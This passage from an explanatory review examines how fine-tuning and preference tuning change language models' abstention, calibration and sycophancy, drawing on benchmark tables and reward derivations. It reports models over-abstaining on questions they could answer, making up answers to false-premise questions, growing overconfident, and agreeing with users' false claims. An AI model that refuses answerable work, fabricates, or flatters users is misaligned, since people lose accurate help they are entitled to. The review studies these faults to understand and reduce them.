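|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta's tuning) | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

DPO raised recall by 10 points in both sizes. How the developers built the preference pairs may help explain this. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the version of the recipe used for a related model, Olmo 2. Responses came from Olmo 2 and 20 outside models, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. Using many models makes it more likely that a pair contrasts an abstention with an answer, and two of the four ratings could favour the abstention. Nobody has tested whether this caused the rise.

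Supervised fine-tuning had a more uneven effect. In the 8B model, recall improved for most kinds of unanswerable question but fell sharply for underspecified context, such as the question about the dog's dose. These changes probably cancelled out in the average, since 12 of the benchmark's 30 sets of questions concern underspecified context. The 70B model showed a similar pattern. Tuning also made the 8B model decline more questions about recent events that it should have answered.

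Recall fell by 2 points after RLVR in the 8B model and by 1 point in the 70B model, but these drops are small compared with the gains from DPO. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers interferes with the handling of uncertainty.

Meta tuned the 8B model with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and its version reached an abstention recall of 66%, 15 points above the finished Tülu 3. Both started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the tuning. Meta's version still abstained on only 69% of questions with underspecified context and 53% of those with a false premise, compared with 95% of stale questions and 82% of those with underspecified intent.

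### Was it the missing prompts?

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the drop on prompts with underspecified context may come from a general lack of such prompts in open training datasets. They did not count these prompts or retrain a model with more of them.

CoCoNot, which is part of Tülu 3's training data, gives the idea some support. It is a collection of prompts that a model should not simply comply with, some because they rest on a false premise or have no known answer. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the mix for Olmo 2 contained 10,983 CoCoNot prompts out of about 939,000, or 1.2%. Seven of AbstentionBench's 30 sets come from CoCoNot's test questions, and none of the seven concerns underspecified context. Tülu 3 therefore had examples of several kinds of question on which its recall rose, and perhaps few examples of underspecified context, on which its recall fell.

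Kirichenko and colleagues treat this overlap as a flaw in the comparison, because CoCoNot's training questions are much like those in the test. Some of the improvement may be limited to questions written in CoCoNot's style. If so, the result would still suggest that a small share of suitable prompts can change a model's behaviour on similar prompts, but not that the change carries over to real users' questions.

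The format of the questions is another possible explanation. Six of the 12 sets on underspecified context are multiple-choice or true-or-false, compared with one of the other 18. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model that has learned to pick one of the options will do so even when none can be right. Adding more prompts like the dog question might not correct this.

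The Tülu 3 results contradict the general claim that preference tuning destroys abstention, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that tuning makes a model worse at handling the kinds of question missing from its data. The sharp drop came before DPO, though, which points most directly to the supervised data. The preference data could have had the same gap, since its prompts came mainly from the supervised set. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one family of models, with only one training run at each size.

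### Four open recipes

In a newer comparison, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested checkpoints from four model families (Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and SmolLM 3) on 1,000 hard factual questions. Every question had an answer, so this tested the limits of the models' knowledge. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%. When told never to abstain, the checkpoints answered 35% to 61% of the questions correctly.

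| Model | Abstention after supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| SmolLM 3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Preference tuning did not lower abstention in any of the four models. Abstention clearly rose in two, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen responses came from a much larger model than the rejected ones. The larger model may have admitted ignorance more often, but Moon did not examine the pairs. RLVR made little difference to abstention in the three models that went through it (the final version of the fourth, SmolLM 3, is a merge of several models). The small decline that Kirichenko and colleagues measured after RLVR may therefore not extend to questions of this kind.

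The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the training stage did. On half of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". This line raised average abstention over all 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%, and from 4% to 54% without any rule about confidence. A low abstention rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't mean that training has removed the behaviour.

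A high abstention rate also doesn't mean that a model abstains on the right questions. The checkpoints could answer 47% of these questions correctly when they had to, but when they could abstain, they did so on 91% and answered only 9%. They withheld a correct answer on at least 38% of all the questions, or about four-fifths of those they could have got right. Abstention also barely changed when the required confidence was raised from 50% to 90%.

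### Reasoning models

The small drop after RLVR led Kirichenko and colleagues to compare two reasoning models with the models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had an abstention recall of 46%, compared with 66% for its parent, Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points. The reasoning models abstained less even on mathematics and science, which their training focused on.

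The written reasoning shows how some of these failures happen. For the question about how fast a ladder slides down a wall, s1.1 wrote, "Oh! The problem didn't state the length of the ladder." It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and chose one of the four answer options. When asked only "How many bolts in total does it take?", it assumed the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

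When the judge evaluated the reasoning along with the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. This raised recall but lowered precision, because the reasoning also included doubts about questions the models could answer. Training a model to abstain whenever its reasoning includes doubt would therefore make it abstain too often.

As Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model answered more questions correctly, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. DeepSeek's model behaved similarly on two of the four datasets. The relationship may differ between models, since OpenAI's o1 had an abstention recall on one set of science questions of 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Across the whole benchmark, o1's recall was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, which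 suggests that a reasoning model need not abstain much less than a non-reasoning one.

The test procedure may have enlarged the gap. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers added the words "Final Answer:" and had it continue from there. Its parent model was not given this cue, and the cue makes a number or a letter a more natural continuation than a request for the missing detail. An instruction to question faulty prompts and say "I don't know" where appropriate raised recall for both standard and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

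The comparison is also weaker evidence about RLVR than it may seem, because developers made R1 Distill and s1.1 with supervised fine-tuning, training existing models to imitate worked reasoning. The data for s1.1 covers only about 1,000 hard problems, nearly all of which have answers, so a dataset this small may be enough to weaken abstention. The "hallucination tax" experiment tests reinforcement learning more directly, because it varies the questions used in that training.

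More recent models show a similar gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and standard versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on 500 AbstentionBench questions and 500 school mathematics problems, some of which had one necessary number removed. The models were told in the prompt that information might be missing and that they should abstain if it was. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the standard versions were better at abstaining. The main statistical test compared the gap between the two skills, so part of that contrast could come from the reasoning models' better answers.

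Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured where in their reasoning the models identified the missing information. They did so within at most about the first quarter of the reasoning text, yet their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models often kept working after they had found the gap, so failing to notice it can't be the whole problem.

For comparison, 83 people judged whether similar questions were answerable. Their accuracy was well above chance, and they spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the others. All of the reasoning models abstained less reliably than these participants, but the people had an easier task. They had seen examples of both kinds of question, and they only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before explaining their choice.

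### Current models at the limits of their knowledge

The strongest models of late 2026 are reasoning models, and some of them abstain often. Their developers don't publish results for each training stage, so the tests below show how often the finished models abstain but not which part of training is responsible.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of difficult factual questions. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above 0. Although the easiest questions have since been removed, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

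Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that about 12% of its answers are wrong. It abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half of the time. For two versions of Gemini 4, that share is only 4%. A low share isn't enough to show good judgement, because a model could reach zero by always abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest share, at 8%.

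Abstention can also fall from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same.

Questions about recent events produce even larger differences. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions about January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. When they could abstain, GPT-6 Astra did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its few answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained 63.7% of the time, and 52.2% of its answers were correct. Yet when Astra had to choose one of four answers, it got 53.8% right, about twice the rate of random guessing, so it evidently had useful information about many of the questions on which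 it abstained. Whether it should have answered them depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### Missing evidence and missing answers

Current models can do well on questions that lack evidence if the test offers abstention as an answer. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models with tools answer questions about land changes from satellite images, and they may always answer "insufficient evidence". That is the correct answer to 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

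Some models also over-abstained. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of attempts at questions that required recognising something in the images, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43%. They usually abstained after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. Astra abstained on 25 of these questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Terra abstained on 28 in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 15 of those correctly every time.

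*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) distinguishes between a general readiness to abstain and the ability to recognise when abstention is needed. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option and once without it. When the correct option was available, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models.

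This may be partly because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that the answer is missing. Astra's abstention rate also had less room to rise because it started high. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how they responded to the change. A developer could raise recall on unanswerable questions by making a model more cautious about all questions, without improving its ability to recognise the unanswerable ones.

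### False premises

A question with a false premise usually comes without an "I don't know" option, so the model has to raise the problem unprompted, and current models often fail to. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. They detected 52% of the flaws on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest detection rate, at 60%. In 400 matched pairs of flawed and sound requests, the models objected to 49% of the flawed ones and 0.55% of the sound ones, so almost all of their failures came from accepting bad premises.

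Results from other tests are higher, though the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model pushed back on false premises 80% of the time, the highest rate among the Claude models compared.

Small models of similar size differ widely in how often they make up answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that it made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, many of them about things that don't exist. On the same questions, the rate was about 26% for a comparable Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model. The on-device model abstained on fewer than 1% of 150 ordinary questions, so its developers could probably make it more cautious before over-abstention became a serious problem.

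## What happens to calibration?

A rule telling a model to abstain when it is less than 75% sure works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Before tuning, language models' confidence usually does match their accuracy on short factual questions. Tuning tends to make them overconfident, and DPO and reinforcement learning do so more than supervised fine-tuning. This overconfidence appears even on tests in which every question has an answer, so a shortage of unanswerable prompts can be only part of the cause.

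### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ answers,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 40 of them its average confidence is 90%, but only 28 answers (70%) are right. On the other 60 its average confidence is 60%, and 33 answers (55%) are right. The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, or 11 percentage points.

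A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. Its ECE is zero, but its answers are no better than random guesses. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

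On multiple-choice questions, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability it gives to each letter. Free-form answers are harder, because a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the confidence. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or interpret hedges such as "probably". These methods can give different results, since a model may give a wrong answer nearly all of its probability and still write "I think".

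### GPT-4 and stated confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched the chance that the option was right. Afterwards the match was much worse. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

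Asking the model how sure it was recovered some of the lost calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. This held even after temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models. The table shows the ECE of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on three sets of factual questions, excluding questions it abstained on.

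| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hedging words, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Stated confidence is still more accurate than token probabilities, but only slightly on two of the three sets, and neither is well calibrated. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, stated confidence was off by 56 points on average. GPT-5 mini's was off by 29 to 33 points across the three sets.

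### Before and after each stage

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on several model families. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the DPO version was poorly calibrated, and the supervised version was better.

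One explanation for base models' calibration is the way they learn. Training on web text penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the text that came next. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence there would reduce the penalty, so training should make that correction if it is easy to learn. The same theory implies that a model will be poorly calibrated when it can't predict its own answer in advance. Consistent with this, base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were badly calibrated (underconfident), even without post-training.

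Other comparisons mostly agree. *DiCal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and that several tuned versions were significantly overconfident. Xiao and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 14% to 20% in preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured confidence at the same stages of Tülu 3 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested for abstention. They asked each 8B checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers given with at least 95% confidence. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The last column is calculated from their counts.

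| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If 95% confidence were well calibrated, no more than 5% of these answers would be wrong. This standard is rough because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is higher than the probability of the whole answer. (An answer of three tokens at 95% each has a probability of about 86%.) Even so, each stage made the model confident in more right answers, and the share of mistakes among its confident answers tripled.

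In Huang and colleagues' test, DPO more than doubled Tülu 3's confident errors, although it raised abstention by 10 points on AbstentionBench. The two results are compatible because Huang's test told the models to reply with only the name of the person, place or thing, so they could not abstain. A model can become more likely to say "I don't know" when that is allowed and also more certain of its guesses when it has to answer.

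The paper's headline claim is that tuning multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 across five pairs of models. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for what appears to be the same Llama base model. The tables are also inconsistent on whether Meta's own tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) isolated the effect of the training method by training Qwen3 4B on the same data in three ways. They averaged the results over seven sets of answerable questions.

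| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning and DPO both lowered the ECE a little, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy, yet they present this as evidence that both methods damage calibration. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much that earlier training harmed calibration. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair much of the damage, at least when the training data covers the same tasks as the test. The data also included examples of judging whether an answer was correct, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning may repair less.

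Results for RLVR point the same way. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that before RLVR, every model it tested had an ECE above 0.3 on mathematics, and that RLVR made the overconfidence worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why more RLVR won't fix this. RLVR can only reinforce responses the model already produces. The study sampled 64 responses to each question, looked at the confidence of each final decision, and concluded that there were no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

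### How rewards sharpen probabilities

The RLHF objective itself can produce overconfidence. Rearranging the equation used earlier to derive DPO gives the best possible model under that objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is 1. For two responses, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels:

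$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, so answers like the first are right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer higher by 1, perhaps because of its style, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training raises the odds from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11.1$, which gives the first answer a probability of 0.92. The model has learned nothing about which answer is true, so answers like the first are still right only 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability would exceed 0.9999.

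The increase would be justified if the reward model identified true answers reliably enough. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$ as the strength of the evidence, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. A factor of $e^2$ is appropriate if the reward model gives the true answer a higher reward in 88% of such pairs. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that only 73% of annotators would prefer the first answer. Even if annotators preferred the true answer 73% of the time, the correct confidence would be about 80%. When $\beta$ is below 1, the formula exaggerates the annotators' preference.

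Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for when a tuned model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the proportion of people who prefer it warrants. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one option.

DPO can push further because most pairs have a single label. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in the DPO loss, the slope of the loss is

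$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is always negative. However wide the gap, widening it reduces the loss a little more. If the dataset contained many conflicting labels for the same pair, the loss would reach its minimum at a finite gap, but a single label looks like unanimous agreement. Huang and colleagues point out that this applies equally to a pair about somebody the model knows nothing about.

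They tested the idea by capping the gap. With ordinary DPO on Mistral 7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass over the data to 2,409 after eight. With the cap, there were 1,559 after eight passes. After one pass, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, so unlimited widening matters mainly in long training runs.

Some sharpening happens without any reward. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled Tülu 3's confident errors before DPO began. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) suggests that a model answering a multiple-choice question is unsure both which option is right and what form the reply should take. Tuning is meant to settle the form, but it can't separate the two, so it also makes the model surer of its choice. The conversational format adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in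 LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

### Rewards for sounding sure

The sharpening argument concerns probabilities, but tuning also changes the confidence models express in words. Zhou and colleagues compared three stages of GPT-3 and found that the base and supervised versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version did the reverse. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Supervised models' ratings were spread fairly widely, but after RLHF or DPO the ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

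To find out why, Leng and colleagues took responses from the original version of RewardBench, attached a made-up high rating (7 to 10) and a made-up low one (0 to 3) to the same response, and compared the scores. ArmoRM, the reward model from the RIP experiments, and a DPO model used as a reward model both consistently favoured the high rating, whether the response was the good one or the bad one in its original pair. When the bad response had the high rating and the good one had the low rating, the reward models chose the bad response much more often than before.

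This fits with annotators' mild dislike of hedging, and the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still favoured confident wording on wrong answers. But Leng and colleagues also note that datasets for training reward models generally contain no prompts that ask for a confidence rating and no responses that give one. The reward model has to extrapolate, and it apparently treats a high confidence rating as a sign of quality. Missing prompts cause miscalibration here, but they are requests for confidence ratings, not unanswerable questions.

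### What missing prompts could explain

Much of this evidence comes from MMLU and other multiple-choice tests, whose questions have a right answer among the options. A model can't lose points on them for failing to notice a false premise or a missing detail such as a dog's weight. Training on more unanswerable prompts might still make a model more careful in general, but a preference pair that rewards asking for the dog's weight gives no information about how much probability the model should assign to option B on a question about antibodies.

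The experiments with fixed data also count against an explanation based only on prompts. Xie and colleagues got an ECE of 0.034 or 0.117 from the same data depending on the training method, and Huang and colleagues changed the number of confident errors by changing only the loss. Xiao and colleagues reduced the ECE of preference-tuned models from 14–20% to 2–7% by further tuning them on question-answering data from the relevant subject, without adding unanswerable questions.

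The more plausible gap is in questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, with Wikipedia pages that get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. But as with the minor official's birthplace, such prompts would help only if the chosen response were "I don't know" rather than a guess.

Even then, the benefit may not show up as better calibration. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to one birthplace, 0.2 to another and 0.5 to "I don't know", and the reward model scores the abstention 1 point lower than either guess. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probabilities become 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The model abstains far less often, but the ratio between the two guesses is still 3 to 2. Rewarding abstention instead would also leave that ratio unchanged. A multiple-choice test that compares only the listed answers would detect neither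 change, so a shortage of "I don't know" examples could make a model much worse at abstaining without affecting its usual calibration scores. This calculation ignores the effect that real training has on other prompts through generalisation.

None of these studies varied the share of unanswerable or knowledge-boundary questions in preference data and then measured calibration. Leng and colleagues came closest by adding a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts used in reinforcement learning. With these prompts, calibration was worse under the original reward model than under one retrained to prefer high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones. The prompts asked the model to state its confidence, but the original reward model still favoured high ratings.

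## What happens to sycophancy?

A question with a false premise, such as what year George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, can elicit sycophancy. If preference data rarely contains such questions, or rarely marks the correction as the chosen response, tuning does little to teach the model to correct users. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this happened with InstructGPT. A better documented cause of sycophancy is that annotators somewhat prefer responses that agree with the user. Experiments support both explanations, although the direct evidence about prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning.

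### Why it matters how often users are wrong

When a user's claim is true, agreeing is usually the better response. Suppose each pair contains one response that agrees and one that disagrees. Annotators choose agreement in 80% of pairs where the user is right and in 30% where the user is wrong. If users are wrong in 10% of the prompts, agreement wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$$

or 75% of comparisons. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones would then add $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1 points, for agreeing with anything. It would reward agreement with false claims even though annotators usually preferred the correction. This bonus would disappear only if users were wrong in 60% of the prompts.

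Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility. If many claims in a dataset are valid, it makes sense to reward agreement with them, but doing so may also teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. As with abstention, the problem shrinks if the reward model can recognise the prompts that need a different response.

A model may accept a false premise about who wrote *Tom Sawyer* because it doesn't know the author, rather than because it is sycophantic. To separate these cases, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) keeps only facts that a model judges correctly.

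### What annotators reward

The best-known study of the labels, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of annotators' choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

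The same researchers tested prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic response higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic response, because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick it as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic response still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

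In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis of labels on three datasets, separating appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The second column below gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns, calculated from their results, cover pairs in which exactly one response agreed inappropriately.

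| Dataset | Lead of the more agreeable response (points) | Pairs with one inappropriate agreement | How often annotators chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 20% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 13% | 50% |

Annotators' preference for agreement was therefore weaker when agreement was wrong, and there was almost no such preference in Community Alignment. There were some large differences within these averages. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

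The third column is also evidence against a shortage of prompts. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena each supplied more than 2,500 pairs that contrasted an inappropriate agreement with a better response, so the reward model had plenty of chances to learn to prefer corrections. But the labels in both datasets slightly favoured the inappropriate agreement, so more prompts labelled like these would not help.

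Many other pairs taught nothing about correction. The Gemini model that graded the responses flagged 42% of those in the two older datasets as inappropriate agreement, which implies that both responses had this fault in roughly a third of pairs. But these counts depend on the grader, as two other models flagged only 31% and 32% of the same responses. "Inappropriate agreement" also covers unwarranted praise and doubtful moral claims as well as false facts.

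### How tuning amplifies a small preference

A slight bias in the labels can produce a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, starting from the formula for the best possible model under the RLHF objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a false claim and $p^*$ the probability after tuning. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the responses that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Then

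$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1 point higher than every correction and $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that agrees with a false claim 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time after tuning. One that starts at 1% would reach only 7%. Tuning therefore does most damage where the starting model is already unsure whether to agree.

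Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. Only pairs that contrast an agreement with a correction can create the gap. When tuning is gentle, its direction depends on the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreement, if the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices. This average can differ from a simple majority. Imagine that agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such match-ups, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is especially convincing. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are

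$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.1$$

and the corrections get the higher average score. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can thus outweigh many mild votes for agreement.

To see how often reward models favor agreement over correction, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

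This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Choosing responses with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so its earlier training must have contributed.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the misconception. Their theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit each prompt separately. Under those assumptions, the share of false-premise prompts makes no difference, because the scores for a prompt's responses depend only on that prompt's labels. The prompt mix matters only because real reward models learn from limited data and generalize across prompts.

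### Training on users who are always right

A small experiment shows how far such a lesson can generalize. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model, on problems about greatest common divisors. Some users asked for the answer, while others proposed one and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the training data contained no sycophancy.

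The model became better at mathematics but also confirmed more of users' wrong answers. This happened on questions about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, and the effect was stronger in mathematics. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when the user suggested no answer, so ignorance does not explain the result.

Adding examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities did not prevent sycophancy on other subjects. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. If preference tuning works similarly, training on FalseQA's obvious false premises may do little to help a model correct subtler ones. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and a dataset in which users are never wrong is far more extreme than any real collection of prompts.

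Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the same task to show that changing the prompts alone can reduce sycophancy. They kept the training responses but added an instruction to each prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." When tested without the instruction, the resulting model was less sycophantic than one trained on the original prompts. Because the instruction accounted for the agreement in the training examples, the model learned less of a general habit of agreeing. The method is sensitive to wording, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

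### Making the user's opinion uninformative

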